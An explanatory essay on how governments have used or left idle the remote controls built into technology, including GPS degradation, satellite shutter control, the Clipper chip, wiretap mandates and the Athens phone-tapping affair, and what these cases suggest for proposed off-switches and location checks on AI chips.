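# When governments use remote controls built into technology, and what that suggests for AI chips

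## What counts as a dormant remote control, and what can happen to one

Someone other than the owner can still control many devices long after they are sold. A phone, car or satellite receiver may depend on a signal or software connection that lets an outside party switch it off, find it or limit what it does. Governments own some of these controls and can order or ask companies to operate others. They have used them very unevenly. For most of the 1990s, the United States routinely degraded the GPS signal for civilian users. It also had the power to make American satellite companies stop photographing a war zone, but it did not use that power when the war in Afghanistan began in 2001. Instead, according to KeepTrack's *Planet Labs Blackout*, a government mapping agency bought the exclusive rights to every picture of the country from Ikonos, a commercial satellite.

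What separates the remote controls that governments use from the ones they leave alone? The answer bears on several proposals for AI chips, which are processors built for the enormous number of simple calculations needed to train and run AI models. A chip's firmware is the low-level software that starts it and governs its basic functions, and the maker can usually update it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why governments look to chips rather than to data or algorithms: outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs buildings and a great deal of electricity; a state can keep advanced chips from particular buyers; and it can count calculations as a rough measure of what a model can do. Export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons, apply at the moment of sale and provide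 no way to check afterwards who has a chip or what it is doing. The proposals would add location checks, licences and off-switches to fill that gap.

### What it takes to use one

A technical means of disabling, tracking or restricting devices is a dormant capability if it exists but is not in regular use. Disabling stops the device, tracking reveals where it is or what its owner does with it, and restricting leaves it running but limits its speed, range or the options available to its user. The differences matter because disabling can interrupt more than intended. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a 2026 proposal for slowing chips down while they run, rejects a full shutdown partly because it would disrupt other work on the same system.

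The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain drew similar distinctions in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008), which described a new class of products, such as video recorders and smartphones, that their makers can alter remotely long after sale. Regulators can control or monitor customers through the maker by having limits designed in, having the product changed after sale, or collecting what it records. Limits fixed at the factory are a marginal case. North Korean law requires radios that can tune only to official broadcasts, but nobody can control such a radio remotely once it has left the factory, so it has no dormant remote control.

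Using a dormant capability takes four things: a technical channel to the device, a key holder (whoever can technically trigger the control), legal authority, and a way to pick the target. A patent case that Zittrain discusses shows how they fit together. TiVo, a maker of video recorders, sued the satellite television company EchoStar in 2004 and won. In August 2006 a federal court in Texas gave EchoStar thirty days to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes, millions of which were already in people's living rooms. The boxes regularly contacted EchoStar for new software, which provided the channel. EchoStar was the key holder because it could load an update that would disable the recorders when they next checked in. Because of the exemption, EchoStar also needed a way to tell the exempt boxes from the rest. The legal authority came from the court's order,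 but that was on hold during an appeal when Zittrain wrote, and no recorder had yet been disabled.

The FBI got further with cars. It realised that the maker of an in-car navigation and emergency system could remotely reprogram it and turn on its microphones, and at least once it secretly ordered an unnamed carmaker to do so. This case had a remote channel, a carmaker that could use it, an order and a particular car to target.

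Much depends on the state's relationship to the key holder. The state may own the control outright, as with GPS, in which case it needs nobody's cooperation. It may require companies by law to build a control in, as with wiretap access to telephone networks. It may attach the control to a licence, as with shutter control over satellite cameras, which New Space Economy's *Censorship and Commercial Earth Observation* (2026) describes as government authority to interrupt or limit a company's normal imaging. Or a manufacturer may hold a control that it built for its own reasons, and the state may later order or ask the manufacturer to use it. Neither EchoStar nor the carmaker had designed its update system for a court or the FBI. This last kind of control costs the state nothing to build, but the company may refuse, go to court, or lose customers if it complies.

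### Open until someone acts, or locked until someone permits

Controls also differ in what happens when nobody acts. A default-open control, like the one in EchoStar's recorders, leaves the device working until the key holder acts. A default-locked control lets the device work only with permission. If the owner cuts the connection, a default-open device keeps working, while a default-locked one stops once its permission runs out.

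So anyone who expects the owner to hide the device has reason to prefer the lock. Petrie (2025) chose a default-locked design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* because no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. The drawback is that a failure at the key holder's end harms honest users too. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys in Petrie's scheme, the chips would never work again.

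The most familiar default-locked control guards American nuclear weapons. The *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020) defines a permissive action link as a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon system that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. President Kennedy ordered such locks in June 1962 for all nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands, including those of American forces, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). An accompanying memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described what a lock might achieve. It might stop one deranged individual, satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control, hold back American or allied troops during a crisis, or, hardest of all, make a weapon useless to whoever seized it by force. Wiesner expected the equipment then available to give "probably decisive" protection against the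 individual and to deter the troops. He thought it inadequate against seizure until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock.

Wiesner also noted that any level of command could hold the code. If the American officer guarding the weapon had it, the weapon would be just as ready to fire as before. Two identical locks can therefore amount to very different controls, depending on who holds the code.

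A permissive action link keeps a weapon locked until someone enters the code. Because it works continuously, it is not dormant, even though no American weapon has needed unlocking in war since 1962. Some American weapons also carry a command disablement system, which fits the definition much better. It stays inactive unless a person triggers it, and then it makes the warhead inoperable by disabling essential components.

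Permissions that lapse and need renewing are harder to classify. Zittrain proposed one such scheme in 2014, modeled on the permissive action link, after the insurgent group ISIS had captured three Iraqi army divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment in Mosul. In Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, he suggested that tanks and missiles could expire on a set date unless a satellite sent them a coded renewal. Renewal would be routine unless, for example, someone had stolen the weapons. The lock is always engaged, and the dormant part is the power to refuse renewal. He considered giving that power to the army that received the weapons, the government that supplied them, or the UN Security Council, where he expected vetoes to block most refusals.

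### The possible outcomes

Several things can happen to a control after someone proposes or builds it, and more than one may happen to the same control.

*Declared use* of a control is use for the purpose its sponsors gave when they introduced it. *Expansion* is use involving a purpose, target or agency that they did not name. Emergency law provides a clear example of expansion. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* (Goitein, 2024), Bush relied on the same declaration to call up reservists for the Iraq war, and President Trump relied on it in 2017 to deal with a chronic shortage of Air Force pilots.

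*Informal use* means getting the effect of a power by request, purchase or pressure without formally invoking it. The purchase of the Afghan pictures is one example, and a request that companies comply with is another. SatNews' *Pentagon Enforces Commercial Satellite Blackout Over Middle East War Zone* (2026) reports that one such request, from the White House, preceded restrictions on imagery of Iran and the surrounding region.

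A control is *idle* when it is in place and available but nobody is known to have used it. This is the least secure verdict, since one leaked document can overturn it. A control is *removed or never deployed* when the state gives it up or a proposal never leads to working equipment. A control is *hijacked* when an outsider uses it without the key holder's consent. For weapons, Zittrain thought hijacking was a bigger concern than the switch failing when needed, because an enemy who hacked it could turn off an army's tanks during a battle.

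### Why counting is hard

Nobody has a good figure for the share of such controls that governments end up using, partly because of secrecy. The carmaker's name stayed hidden even after the FBI's order became known, and there is no way to know how many similar orders never became public. Secrecy also makes the use of legal powers hard to measure. American presidents keep "presidential emergency action documents", secret papers that assert emergency powers outside the statutes, and Goitein calls the public record on them scant.

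News coverage biases the count in the opposite direction. Newspapers report it when a government cuts off a network but not when a government leaves a switch untouched for thirty years, so a list compiled from newspapers will include many uses and few idle controls.

Threats are a further difficulty, because a power can have effects without anyone invoking it. At a Senate hearing in May 2024, Gene Healy of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave two examples from 2019. Both concern the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most American sanctions. Trump threatened to use it to impose tariffs on Mexico unless Mexico acted against migration. He later cited it while telling American companies to look for alternatives to China, and the markets fell briefly. Trump carried out neither threat at the time, as Healy observed in *Restoring Congressional Oversight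 Over Emergency Powers*, so a tally of invocations would include neither. In his second term, Trump used the act to impose tariffs on nearly every country.

At least one catalogue avoids the bias of the newspapers, because its compilers started with the powers and then looked for uses. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, spent two years listing every statutory power that a president gains by declaring a national emergency. For each one, it worked out when and in what circumstances presidents had invoked it. It finished in December 2018 and has updated the list since. Goitein (2025) puts the total at 137 provisions in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. In Senate testimony the year before, she said that nearly 70% of the powers had never been invoked. If that share still held for the later total, presidents had never used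 about 95 of the powers and had used about 40 at least once.

The average hides how unevenly presidents have used the catalogue, with a small part in constant use and most of it rarely or never used. Presidents had declared 79 national emergencies by May 2024, and 72 of those served wholly or mainly to impose economic sanctions on foreign actors. Past restraint is also not a safe guide to future use. Trump declared nine national emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, compared with eleven in President Biden's four years, and Goitein judges that almost all of the nine were ways of sidestepping Congress.

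The 70% may not carry over to technical controls, because legal powers differ from them in two ways. First, a legal power supplies only one of the four things that use requires. Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president, in a war or under threat of one, seize or shut down "any facility or station for wire communication", and some have called it a potential internet kill switch. But somebody would still have to reach the networks and turn them off. Second, the use of legal powers is easier to observe, since a president must publish an emergency declaration and name the powers it will draw on, while a software update can go out quietly.

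There are two reasons to expect technical controls to be used more than the average statute. First, Congress can leave a power on the books for decades at no expense, but someone has to build and maintain a technical control, and people rarely do so without some use in mind. Second, technical controls can make enforcement cheaper, and Zittrain argued that where the cost of enforcement has limited a law's reach, lowering that cost will extend it.

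The main argument on the other side is that a technical control, unlike a statute, may lose its effect with use, because its targets can switch to equipment or services that the key holder cannot control. Zittrain found that most early attempts to lock music and books with software had failed, often because users cracked the locks or buyers rejected the products. A key holder who doubts that a control will survive its first use has good reason to save it for an emergency. That could keep some technical controls idle for a very long time, but 70% still looks too high as a guess for controls that somebody has paid to build.

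## GPS accuracy and satellite photographs: American controls from 1990 to 2026

GPS, the American satellite navigation system, has a military signal and a public one. In March 1990 the Defense Department began deliberately degrading the public signal, a practice called Selective Availability. The government did this almost continuously for ten years and then gave it up. In 1992 Congress set up licences for private companies to photograph the Earth from orbit, and the licences came to include shutter control, a power to make the companies stop photographing. The government has apparently never formally used shutter control, although it has more than once got much the same result by paying companies or asking them.

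### The deliberate error in GPS

A GPS receiver finds its position by timing radio signals from satellites. Each satellite broadcasts its position in orbit and the time on its atomic clock, and the delay before the signal arrives shows how far away the satellite is. Four such distances are enough to calculate the receiver's position. The Pentagon had meant the public signal to give only rough positions, but tests in the 1970s showed that cheap receivers using it were several times more accurate than expected, and anyone could buy one, including an enemy.

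The United States limited the accuracy of civilian GPS by adding an error to the satellites' clock signals. Radio waves travel about 30 metres in 100 billionths of a second, so a clock error of that size makes a satellite seem 30 metres nearer or farther than it is. The error drifted over minutes, and only receivers with a military key could remove it. The official accuracy for civilians was 100 metres, 95% of the time. The National Geodetic Survey, a federal mapping agency, later compared positions measured at a fixed station just before and just after the practice ended. It found that 95% of the positions fell within 45 metres of the true point with the error, and within 6.3 metres without it.

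The Pentagon had to suspend the control less than five months after activating it. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and American forces in Saudi Arabia needed to find their way across a desert with few landmarks. Military receivers were scarce, so the Pentagon bought thousands of commercial ones. According to published counts, the region had about 4,500 commercial sets and fewer than 900 military ones, so the deliberate error would have misled mostly American troops. The Pentagon switched the error off for everyone, including Iraq, and restored it in 1991. *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a study for the White House science office by Scott Pace and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, covers the episode.

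Civilians meanwhile learned to remove the error without a key, through differential correction. A ground station at a precisely known location compares the true distance to each satellite with the distance that the signal implies. The difference is the error, which is nearly the same for every receiver within a few hundred kilometres. The station broadcasts the error by radio, and nearby receivers subtract it. Because the deliberate error took minutes to change, a correction a few seconds old still worked. The method also removed natural errors, such as those from the upper atmosphere, so a civilian with a correction could get a more accurate position than a soldier with only a key.

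The US Coast Guard built a network of these stations for ships and promised accuracy of ten metres or better, and the Federal Aviation Administration planned a similar service for aircraft. Two government agencies were therefore spending money to remove an error that another part of the government was paying to add. Pace and colleagues also had to consider what an enemy could do with differential corrections, because Selective Availability did not protect against them.

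A National Research Council panel recommended in 1995 that the Pentagon set the error to zero immediately. President Clinton instead promised in March 1996 to end the practice within a decade, giving the armed forces time to prepare, with a presidential review every year from 2000. He ended it at the first opportunity, on 1 May 2000. He said that, according to threat assessments, this would have minimal impact on national security, and that the United States had shown it could deny GPS signals region by region. The satellites could still produce the error, but the government no longer used it. In September 2007 the government announced that it would buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature. The first of them went into orbit in December 2018.

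According to some stories, Washington had practised regional denial before Clinton mentioned it. The best known concerns Kargil, where India fought Pakistani forces in the mountains of Kashmir in 1999. In Indian press accounts, many written years later to explain why India built its own navigation satellites, the United States refused India GPS data for the area. These accounts seem to rest on Indian recollection, with no American record to confirm them. A local switch-off from orbit is also physically unlikely, because each satellite serves about a third of the globe and an error aimed at Kashmir would have spread across much of Asia. Every civilian receiver in the world was already getting the degraded signal in 1999. If Washington refused India something, it was more likely access to the better military signal, which it could have withheld without switching anything off.

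### Who can order a satellite company to stop

The US government never used shutter control routinely. It grew out of the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, which lets the Secretary of Commerce license private imaging satellites. None existed when Congress passed the act. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) handles the licences.

Detailed rules took effect in August 2000. The companies disliked them at once because an order could last for any length of time, which made revenue hard to predict, and because the rules set no standard for what counted as a threat. Barbara Cochran, who led an association of broadcast news directors, called them "fundamentally unconstitutional" because officials could block publication without going to a judge. John Baker, an analyst at RAND, predicted in Space Business News' *Remote Sensing Regulations Raise Concerns Among Industry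 Players* that nobody would know how the rules worked until a major security crisis forced the government to apply them. When such a crisis came thirteen months later, the government did not apply them.

*Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the current procedure, and a formal order is now called a "limited-operations directive". The Secretary of Defense decides whether national security requires one, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Secretary of State decides when the reason is foreign policy or an international obligation. Neither can delegate the decision. The departments are supposed to seek agreement first unless there is no time, but either secretary's decision is enough. Commerce must impose the order immediately even if its own secretary objects,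 and can only take the objection to the White House, where the president may settle it.

The procedure also limits what that cabinet member can ask for. The order should cover the smallest area for the shortest period necessary, and officials must consider milder measures, such as delaying or blurring pictures. The determination must describe the interest at risk.

A company subject to these orders must be able to obey one at any moment, even when none is in force. It has to give Commerce a contact person and have strong encryption ready, and inspectors may ask it to demonstrate compliance as if an order had just arrived.

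But the 2020 rules also shrank the set of companies that the government can order to limit their operations. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the notice that introduced the rules, sorts satellites into three tiers by what competitors offer. Tier 1 satellites produce data customers can already get from sources outside American licensing, and their owners are exempt from limited-operations directives. The directives still apply to Tier 2 satellites, which have only American competitors, and to Tier 3 satellites, which have none. If a foreign competitor catches up with a Tier 2 satellite, Commerce can move that satellite to Tier 1.

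NOAA reasoned that restricting American companies achieves little when foreign companies sell the same pictures. More than 40 other countries had imaging satellites by 2020. American licences kept companies from selling radar images with detail finer than half a metre, while foreign competitors sold images with detail down to about a quarter of a metre. Some companies had arguably set up abroad because of the American rules.

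A separate restriction on satellite images of Israel weakened in the same way. Under a law from the 1990s, American companies may not sell images of the country that are sharper than those available commercially elsewhere. According to Kruczek's *When Washington Closes the Shutter*, the limit stayed at two metres long after foreign companies had begun selling sharper images. NOAA lowered it to 0.4 metres in 2020, after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries were already doing so.

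The US government appears never to have issued a formal shutter-control order. *Blind Spots* (2026), an investigation by the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), reports that the government "has never formally invoked that authority". The claim is credible because an order would leave traces. A cabinet secretary would have to make a determination, Commerce would have to notify the company, and the company would have to explain itself to its customers. But several of the agencies involved declined to comment to CJR, and secrecy could have hidden a short or narrow order. Kruczek writes that the government has used the authority "or its financial equivalent" in every significant military operation since 2001, but his American wartime examples are a purchase and a request, neither of which is a formal order.

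### Buying every picture, and closing an account

The National Imagery and Mapping Agency bought exclusive rights to Ikonos pictures on 7 October 2001, the day American air strikes on Afghanistan began, covering pictures back to 11 September. Ikonos was then the only commercial satellite that could show details a metre across. According to Kruczek, the agency paid the satellite's owner, Space Imaging, more than $1.9 million for the initial coverage. The agency appears to have let the exclusive deal lapse in early December, after two months, so Kruczek's figure of about five months looks too long.

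The government could have kept the images from the public for free by issuing an order. Paying instead gave Space Imaging a reason to cooperate and left news organisations with no order to challenge in court. Reporters Without Borders called the deal "disguised censorship", while a manager at Space Imaging called it "a wonderful business transaction". The deal was cheap because one contract covered the whole market. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, now runs more than 200 satellites alone, and buying all the images that it and its competitors produce would cost far more.

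In March 2025 the United States restricted a partner's access to satellite pictures without using shutter control. It had been buying unclassified commercial pictures and sharing them with Ukraine through an online platform. When President Trump paused intelligence and aid to Ukraine, the government suspended the country's access to the platform, then restored it within about a week. Companies could still photograph Ukraine and sell pictures directly to its government. The suspension required no finding from a cabinet secretary and only the cooperation of the US government's own contractor. CJR found that companies such as Vantor, then called Maxar, nevertheless noticed more foreign governments wanting their own satellites afterwards.

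### Planet Labs and the Iran war

The largest test so far began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Planet photographs most of the Earth's land once a day. Newspapers used its pictures to show damage that officials had not disclosed, and to show that an American missile had probably hit a school in the town of Minab, killing about 175 people.

Planet restricted its pictures in three steps. On 6 March it announced a 96-hour delay for new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. On 11 March it lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. On 4 April it indefinitely stopped releasing images of the region, including those it had taken since 9 March. Planet said it had imposed the earlier delays, after talking to experts inside and outside government, to keep Iran from using the pictures to attack allied forces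 and civilians. For the last step it cited a government request that all satellite imagery companies withhold pictures "voluntarily". It offered to release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reported that Planet expected the policy to last until the conflict ended.

Planet ended the "indefinite" hold in early July, reopening access to about 250,000 pictures taken since 9 March. The pictures document damage to almost 800 Iranian military sites, according to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026). SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) also reported that access had been restored.

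By November Planet was again restricting pictures at the government's request, and the affected area had grown to include wide parts of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) cites a New York Times finding that the area included places where American forces are not officially stationed. It is unclear exactly when the restrictions returned or how complete they are. A Planet picture of a Saudi airport from 18 September did reach the press. On 30 November Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) still described limits on Planet's pictures, including pictures of Gaza and southern Lebanon that people use to assess civilian damage.

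The stated aim was to protect troops, and the first delays fit it well. A target such as a parked aircraft or a mobile radar can move in a few days, which makes an old picture much less useful to an attacker. The indefinite hold is harder to explain as troop protection. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem", and guessed that embarrassment over what the pictures had revealed was the reason for the indefinite hold. Nobody has produced a document to support his guess, but if it is right, the government asked for more than its stated purpose required.

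The effect on Iran was probably small. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used any American company's pictures. Iran had its own satellite, built by a Chinese company, and in May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with imagery. Iran also published pictures of its strikes on American bases. The Washington Post checked them against older Planet images and free European ones, and counted damage to 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites.

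Journalists found substitutes too, but these were often worse. The free images from Europe's Sentinel satellites show details no smaller than about ten metres, which is too coarse to tell a damaged building from an intact one next door. Airbus sells sharper images for a few hundred dollars each, so a newsroom has to know where to look before it buys. Researchers also lost Planet's daily worldwide coverage, which had let them come across events that nobody had reported.

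Washington could also influence some foreign suppliers. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) cites a delay in July of imagery over the Gulf of Oman, under European export controls, after a US diplomatic request. The United Arab Emirates now has five radar satellites, fully operational since June, that Washington cannot switch off. But a Finnish company helped make them, and Kelevitch concludes that the Gulf states have exchanged dependence on the United States for dependence on Finland, China and Turkey.

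### Whether Planet could have refused

Planet called its decision voluntary, and some evidence supports this. It had delayed pictures of Gaza in 2023, and its first two steps in March came before the request it cited in April. Vantor, its main American competitor, also restricted pictures of the region. Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that it was following a policy it had held for years. Companies also have their own reasons to withhold pictures that might help to kill people.

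Kruczek argues instead that the licence gave the government power to enforce the request. Planet had accepted shutter control when it took its licence, so the government could have ordered it to comply if it refused. That is correct for a satellite in Tier 2 or Tier 3. But NOAA replaced the older licences in 2020, and the owner of a Tier 1 satellite no longer has to obey such orders. Planet's satellites produce several kinds of picture, and foreign companies sell close equivalents of at least some. If Commerce put those satellites in Tier 1, the government could not have backed its request with the threat of a shutter-control order.

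Government spending is the more convincing source of pressure. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), which draws on the New York Times, describes the government as the companies' main customer. Defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business and expanded by more than 50% in 2025. The company had recently won a $12.8 million award from the agency that maps and analyses imagery for the Pentagon, and a place among the contractors for a missile-defence programme with a ceiling of $151 billion. An official asking Planet for a favour would not need to mention any of this. No company has publicly refused, so the consequences of refusing are unknown, but Planet had much more to lose from displeasing the government as a customer than from displeasing its licensing office.

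A request also frees the government from the conditions that come with an order. In April the government did not have to describe in writing the interest at risk, or show that all of Iran and the Gulf was the smallest area necessary. Nor did it have to defend an order in court against the constitutional objection that Cochran raised in 2000, though that objection might fail, because courts may treat an order to a satellite company differently from one to a newspaper. The result also conflicted with the promise in NOAA's 2020 notice that American industry would never face tighter limits than its foreign competitors.

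### Why one control ended and the other stayed idle

The Pentagon owned the GPS signal and had to degrade it for everyone or for nobody, so in 1990 the error also affected American infantry. Cheap corrections later removed most of the error's intended effect, but the government still had to pay for stations that corrected the signal for ships and aircraft. It made little sense for the government to keep paying for a control that had lost most of its benefit.

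Under shutter control, companies lose sales, and journalists and aid workers lose pictures. The government loses little, because a hold on public sales does not stop Planet's satellites from photographing the region or the Pentagon from buying the pictures. Foreign competition has weakened shutter control, much as differential correction weakened Selective Availability, but it has not given the government a comparable reason to abolish it. As long as companies agree to sell exclusive rights or to honour a request, officials can get most of the effect without an order. Anyone counting only formal orders would therefore class shutter control as an unused power, even though the companies' customers have twice lost access to pictures of an American war.

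The informal arrangement may not last. In the autumn of 2026 the House Intelligence Committee asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole commercial imagery industry, especially the companies that regularly supply the government. Its sponsors want tighter control over what those companies sell abroad. Kevin O'Connell, whom NEWSru.co.il identifies as head of the Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply pictures of the same places.

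## Wiretap access and orders to technology companies, 1993 to 2026

Wiretaps and off-switches both put a trigger inside equipment that belongs to somebody else, although a tapped phone keeps working and its owner notices nothing. A wiretap needs a channel, a key holder, legal authority and a way to pick the target, all of which a court also needed to disable EchoStar's recorders. It is a form of tracking because it reveals what people do with their devices. Access powers are also useful for comparison because some governments publish yearly counts of how often they use them.

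### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls and data while leaving the government a way to decrypt them. The government would keep a copy of each device's secret key, a method called key escrow (Blaze 2011, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*).

Each chip had a serial number and its own secret key, called the unit key. Two government agencies each held one share of the unit key, and both shares were needed to reconstruct it. When two people began an encrypted call, their chips agreed on a session key for that call. Each chip encrypted the session key with its unit key and sent the result, along with its serial number, in a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. A "family key" common to all the chips encrypted the whole block. Police with a wiretap would record the call and the block, decrypt the block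 with the family key and read the serial number. They would then ask the two agencies for their shares, combine them into the unit key, recover the session key and decrypt the call.

A caller could have defeated all this by leaving out the block or sending a false one, so a Clipper chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a block that passed its check. But the chip did not have the other chip's unit key, so it could not check whether the block held a real copy of the session key. It could test only a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed partly from the session key, which both chips had.

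Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found the weakness using a card that the National Security Agency (NSA) had given him to experiment with, and published it in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994). A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so a cheater could try random blocks on a chip until one passed. The other caller's chip would then accept the block, but police who opened it would find nonsense instead of the key. The cheater could therefore use the NSA's strong encryption without the back door.

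The government's standards agency replied in June 1994 that the design had met its basic objective, and described key escrow as available to the private sector on a "strictly voluntary basis" (NIST, 1994). Voluntary adoption was probably a bigger problem than the checksum. Criminals and many other people had no reason to choose encryption that the government had announced it could read. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the chip, a phone encryptor that cost over $1,000 and worked only if the other caller had one too, while software could increasingly do the same job for almost nothing.

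The government had tried hard to create a market for Clipper. AT&T had announced an encryptor with no back door, but officials persuaded it to switch to Clipper by promising to buy a significant quantity. They also used export controls, under which companies could not expect a licence to export products with strong encryption but no escrow. By the end of the decade the government had given up and relaxed the export rules. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw he found.

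Clipper is a poor example of official restraint, because the government had the keys but there were hardly any calls to use them on. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, now cites Clipper when it argues against building controls into its own products.

### Networks built for wiretapping

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires phone carriers to be able to isolate one customer's calls and deliver a copy to the police. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, a tap on a carrier's premises can start only with a court order or other lawful authorisation, and with "the affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier". The act also bars police from dictating the design of a carrier's equipment.

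In an ordinary criminal case, investigators get an order from a judge and take it to the carrier. An employee enters the target's number, and the switch (the computer that connects calls) sends a copy of each call to a line the police use. The customer can't avoid the tap by buying a different phone, because the tap is in the network.

American judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, according to the latest official count, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Federal judges approved 873 and state judges 862. Narcotics were the most serious offence in 51% of the applications. The total was 24% lower than in 2024 and 58% lower than in 2015, when it was 4,148. Much of the fall since 2024 came from the Drug Enforcement Administration, whose wiretaps dropped from 1,157 to 416 after it cleared a backlog of cases in 2024.

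These figures are incomplete. According to the judiciary's summary, U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026), the count excludes foreign intelligence surveillance, which has its own court. The full report omits submissions that failed its quality checks, and for 329 wiretaps the judge filed a report but the prosecutor did not. Prosecutors may also disagree about what they have to report, according to a 2021 Federal Judicial Center study quoted by the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder. However, the total does include hidden microphones that don't use a phone network. It also doesn't show how many of the taps would have been impossible without CALEA, since police tapped phones long before 1994. But wiretapping is clearly in regular use, so the capability is no longer dormant.

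The act originally covered telephone companies and exempted "information services". It also had a clause that let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) add any service that replaced a substantial part of local telephone service. In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to use that clause. The following year the FCC extended the act to broadband providers and internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2006, and the companies had to comply by May 2007. This was an expansion to new targets, although Congress had allowed for one.

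The wiretap access requirements still did not cover messaging apps, and carriers do not have to decrypt messages to which they have no key. For a long time, encryption rarely hindered wiretaps. Blaze observed that police encountered it in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010 and that it never stopped them. In 2025 they encountered it in 525 of 1,735 wiretaps and could not read the messages in 486. Most people who used encrypted apps were not trying to escape the police, but the effect is the same as substitution, because the carrier can copy the traffic but neither it nor the police can read it.

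### Finding a phone

In 1996 the FCC ordered mobile carriers to tell emergency dispatchers where a caller was. At first carriers only had to give the location of the nearest tower. From October 2001 they had to start estimating the caller's own position, to within 50 to 300 metres depending on the method. Some put GPS receivers in handsets, while others compared signals at several towers.

The mandate gave carriers a reason to build a way to measure a particular phone's position on demand. Records of which towers a phone had used existed independently of the mandate. A network must know which tower is near a phone to deliver a call, and carriers kept the records for their own purposes, which the U.S. Supreme Court said included finding weak spots in the network and charging for roaming.

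Police used the old tower records as well as the new measurements, and the best-known American case, *Carpenter v. United States*, concerned the records. The FBI was investigating a series of robberies and had the suspects' phone numbers. Prosecutors obtained court orders for the tower records by showing "reasonable grounds" to think them relevant, a lower standard than the probable cause needed for a search warrant. The records covered 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's movements and put his phone near four of the robberies (Justia, *Carpenter v. United States*, 2018), and a jury convicted him.

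The Supreme Court ruled in 2018, by five votes to four, that obtaining carriers' records of a phone's past locations was a search and that police would generally need a warrant. It did not rule on live tracking or on records covering less than a week. Carriers remained free to collect the records.

The Carpenter case is weak evidence that a safety mandate turns into police surveillance, since his carriers would have had those records without the mandate. Live tracking is a better example. Police can ask a carrier to "ping" a phone, which makes the network report the phone's location, sometimes every few minutes. Australian police can authorise this themselves, without a judge. Their watchdog recommended in *Ombudsman Oversight of Covert Electronic Surveillance* (Anderson 2025) that officers consider the effect on privacy before changing how often they ping a phone. Police in Victoria accepted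 the recommendation, but police in New South Wales did not.

Police also use location data that companies keep without being required to. Google's Location History recorded the positions of hundreds of millions of users who had switched it on, to within about 20 metres, every two minutes. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reports that police used warrants to search this database thousands of times a year, typically to find out who had been near a crime scene. In June 2026, in *United States v. Chatrie*, the Supreme Court extended its reasoning in *Carpenter* to two hours of such data. By then Google had moved the records from its own servers to users' phones, so it would have nothing to hand over in response to a warrant. Google could do this because it had no duty to keep the data, whereas a carrier cannot give up a capability that the law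 requires it to have.

### When outsiders use the intercept system

Spies tapped about 100 phones on Vodafone Greece's network between August 2004 and March 2005, including those of the prime minister, his wife and several ministers. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the operation from parliamentary testimony and technical records.

Ericsson, a Swedish company, supplied Vodafone's switches. Its wiretap system had two parts. Software in the switch did the tapping, and a separate management program let staff enter court orders and kept a record of them. Vodafone had received the tapping software in a routine upgrade in early 2003 but had never bought the management program. Activating the system legitimately would have cost millions of dollars in extra hardware, software and passwords, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*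 (Schneier, 2006).

The intruders altered 29 blocks of the switch's code so that it started taps directly, without the management program, and sent a copy of each call to mobile phones they controlled. An auditor could normally have compared the taps running in the switch with the orders in the management program, but Vodafone did not have that program and so had no list of orders. The intruders also kept the tapped numbers in a part of the switch's memory that was hidden from the rest of the system. On 24 January 2005, they updated their software, which stopped some text messages from arriving and led to the discovery of the taps.

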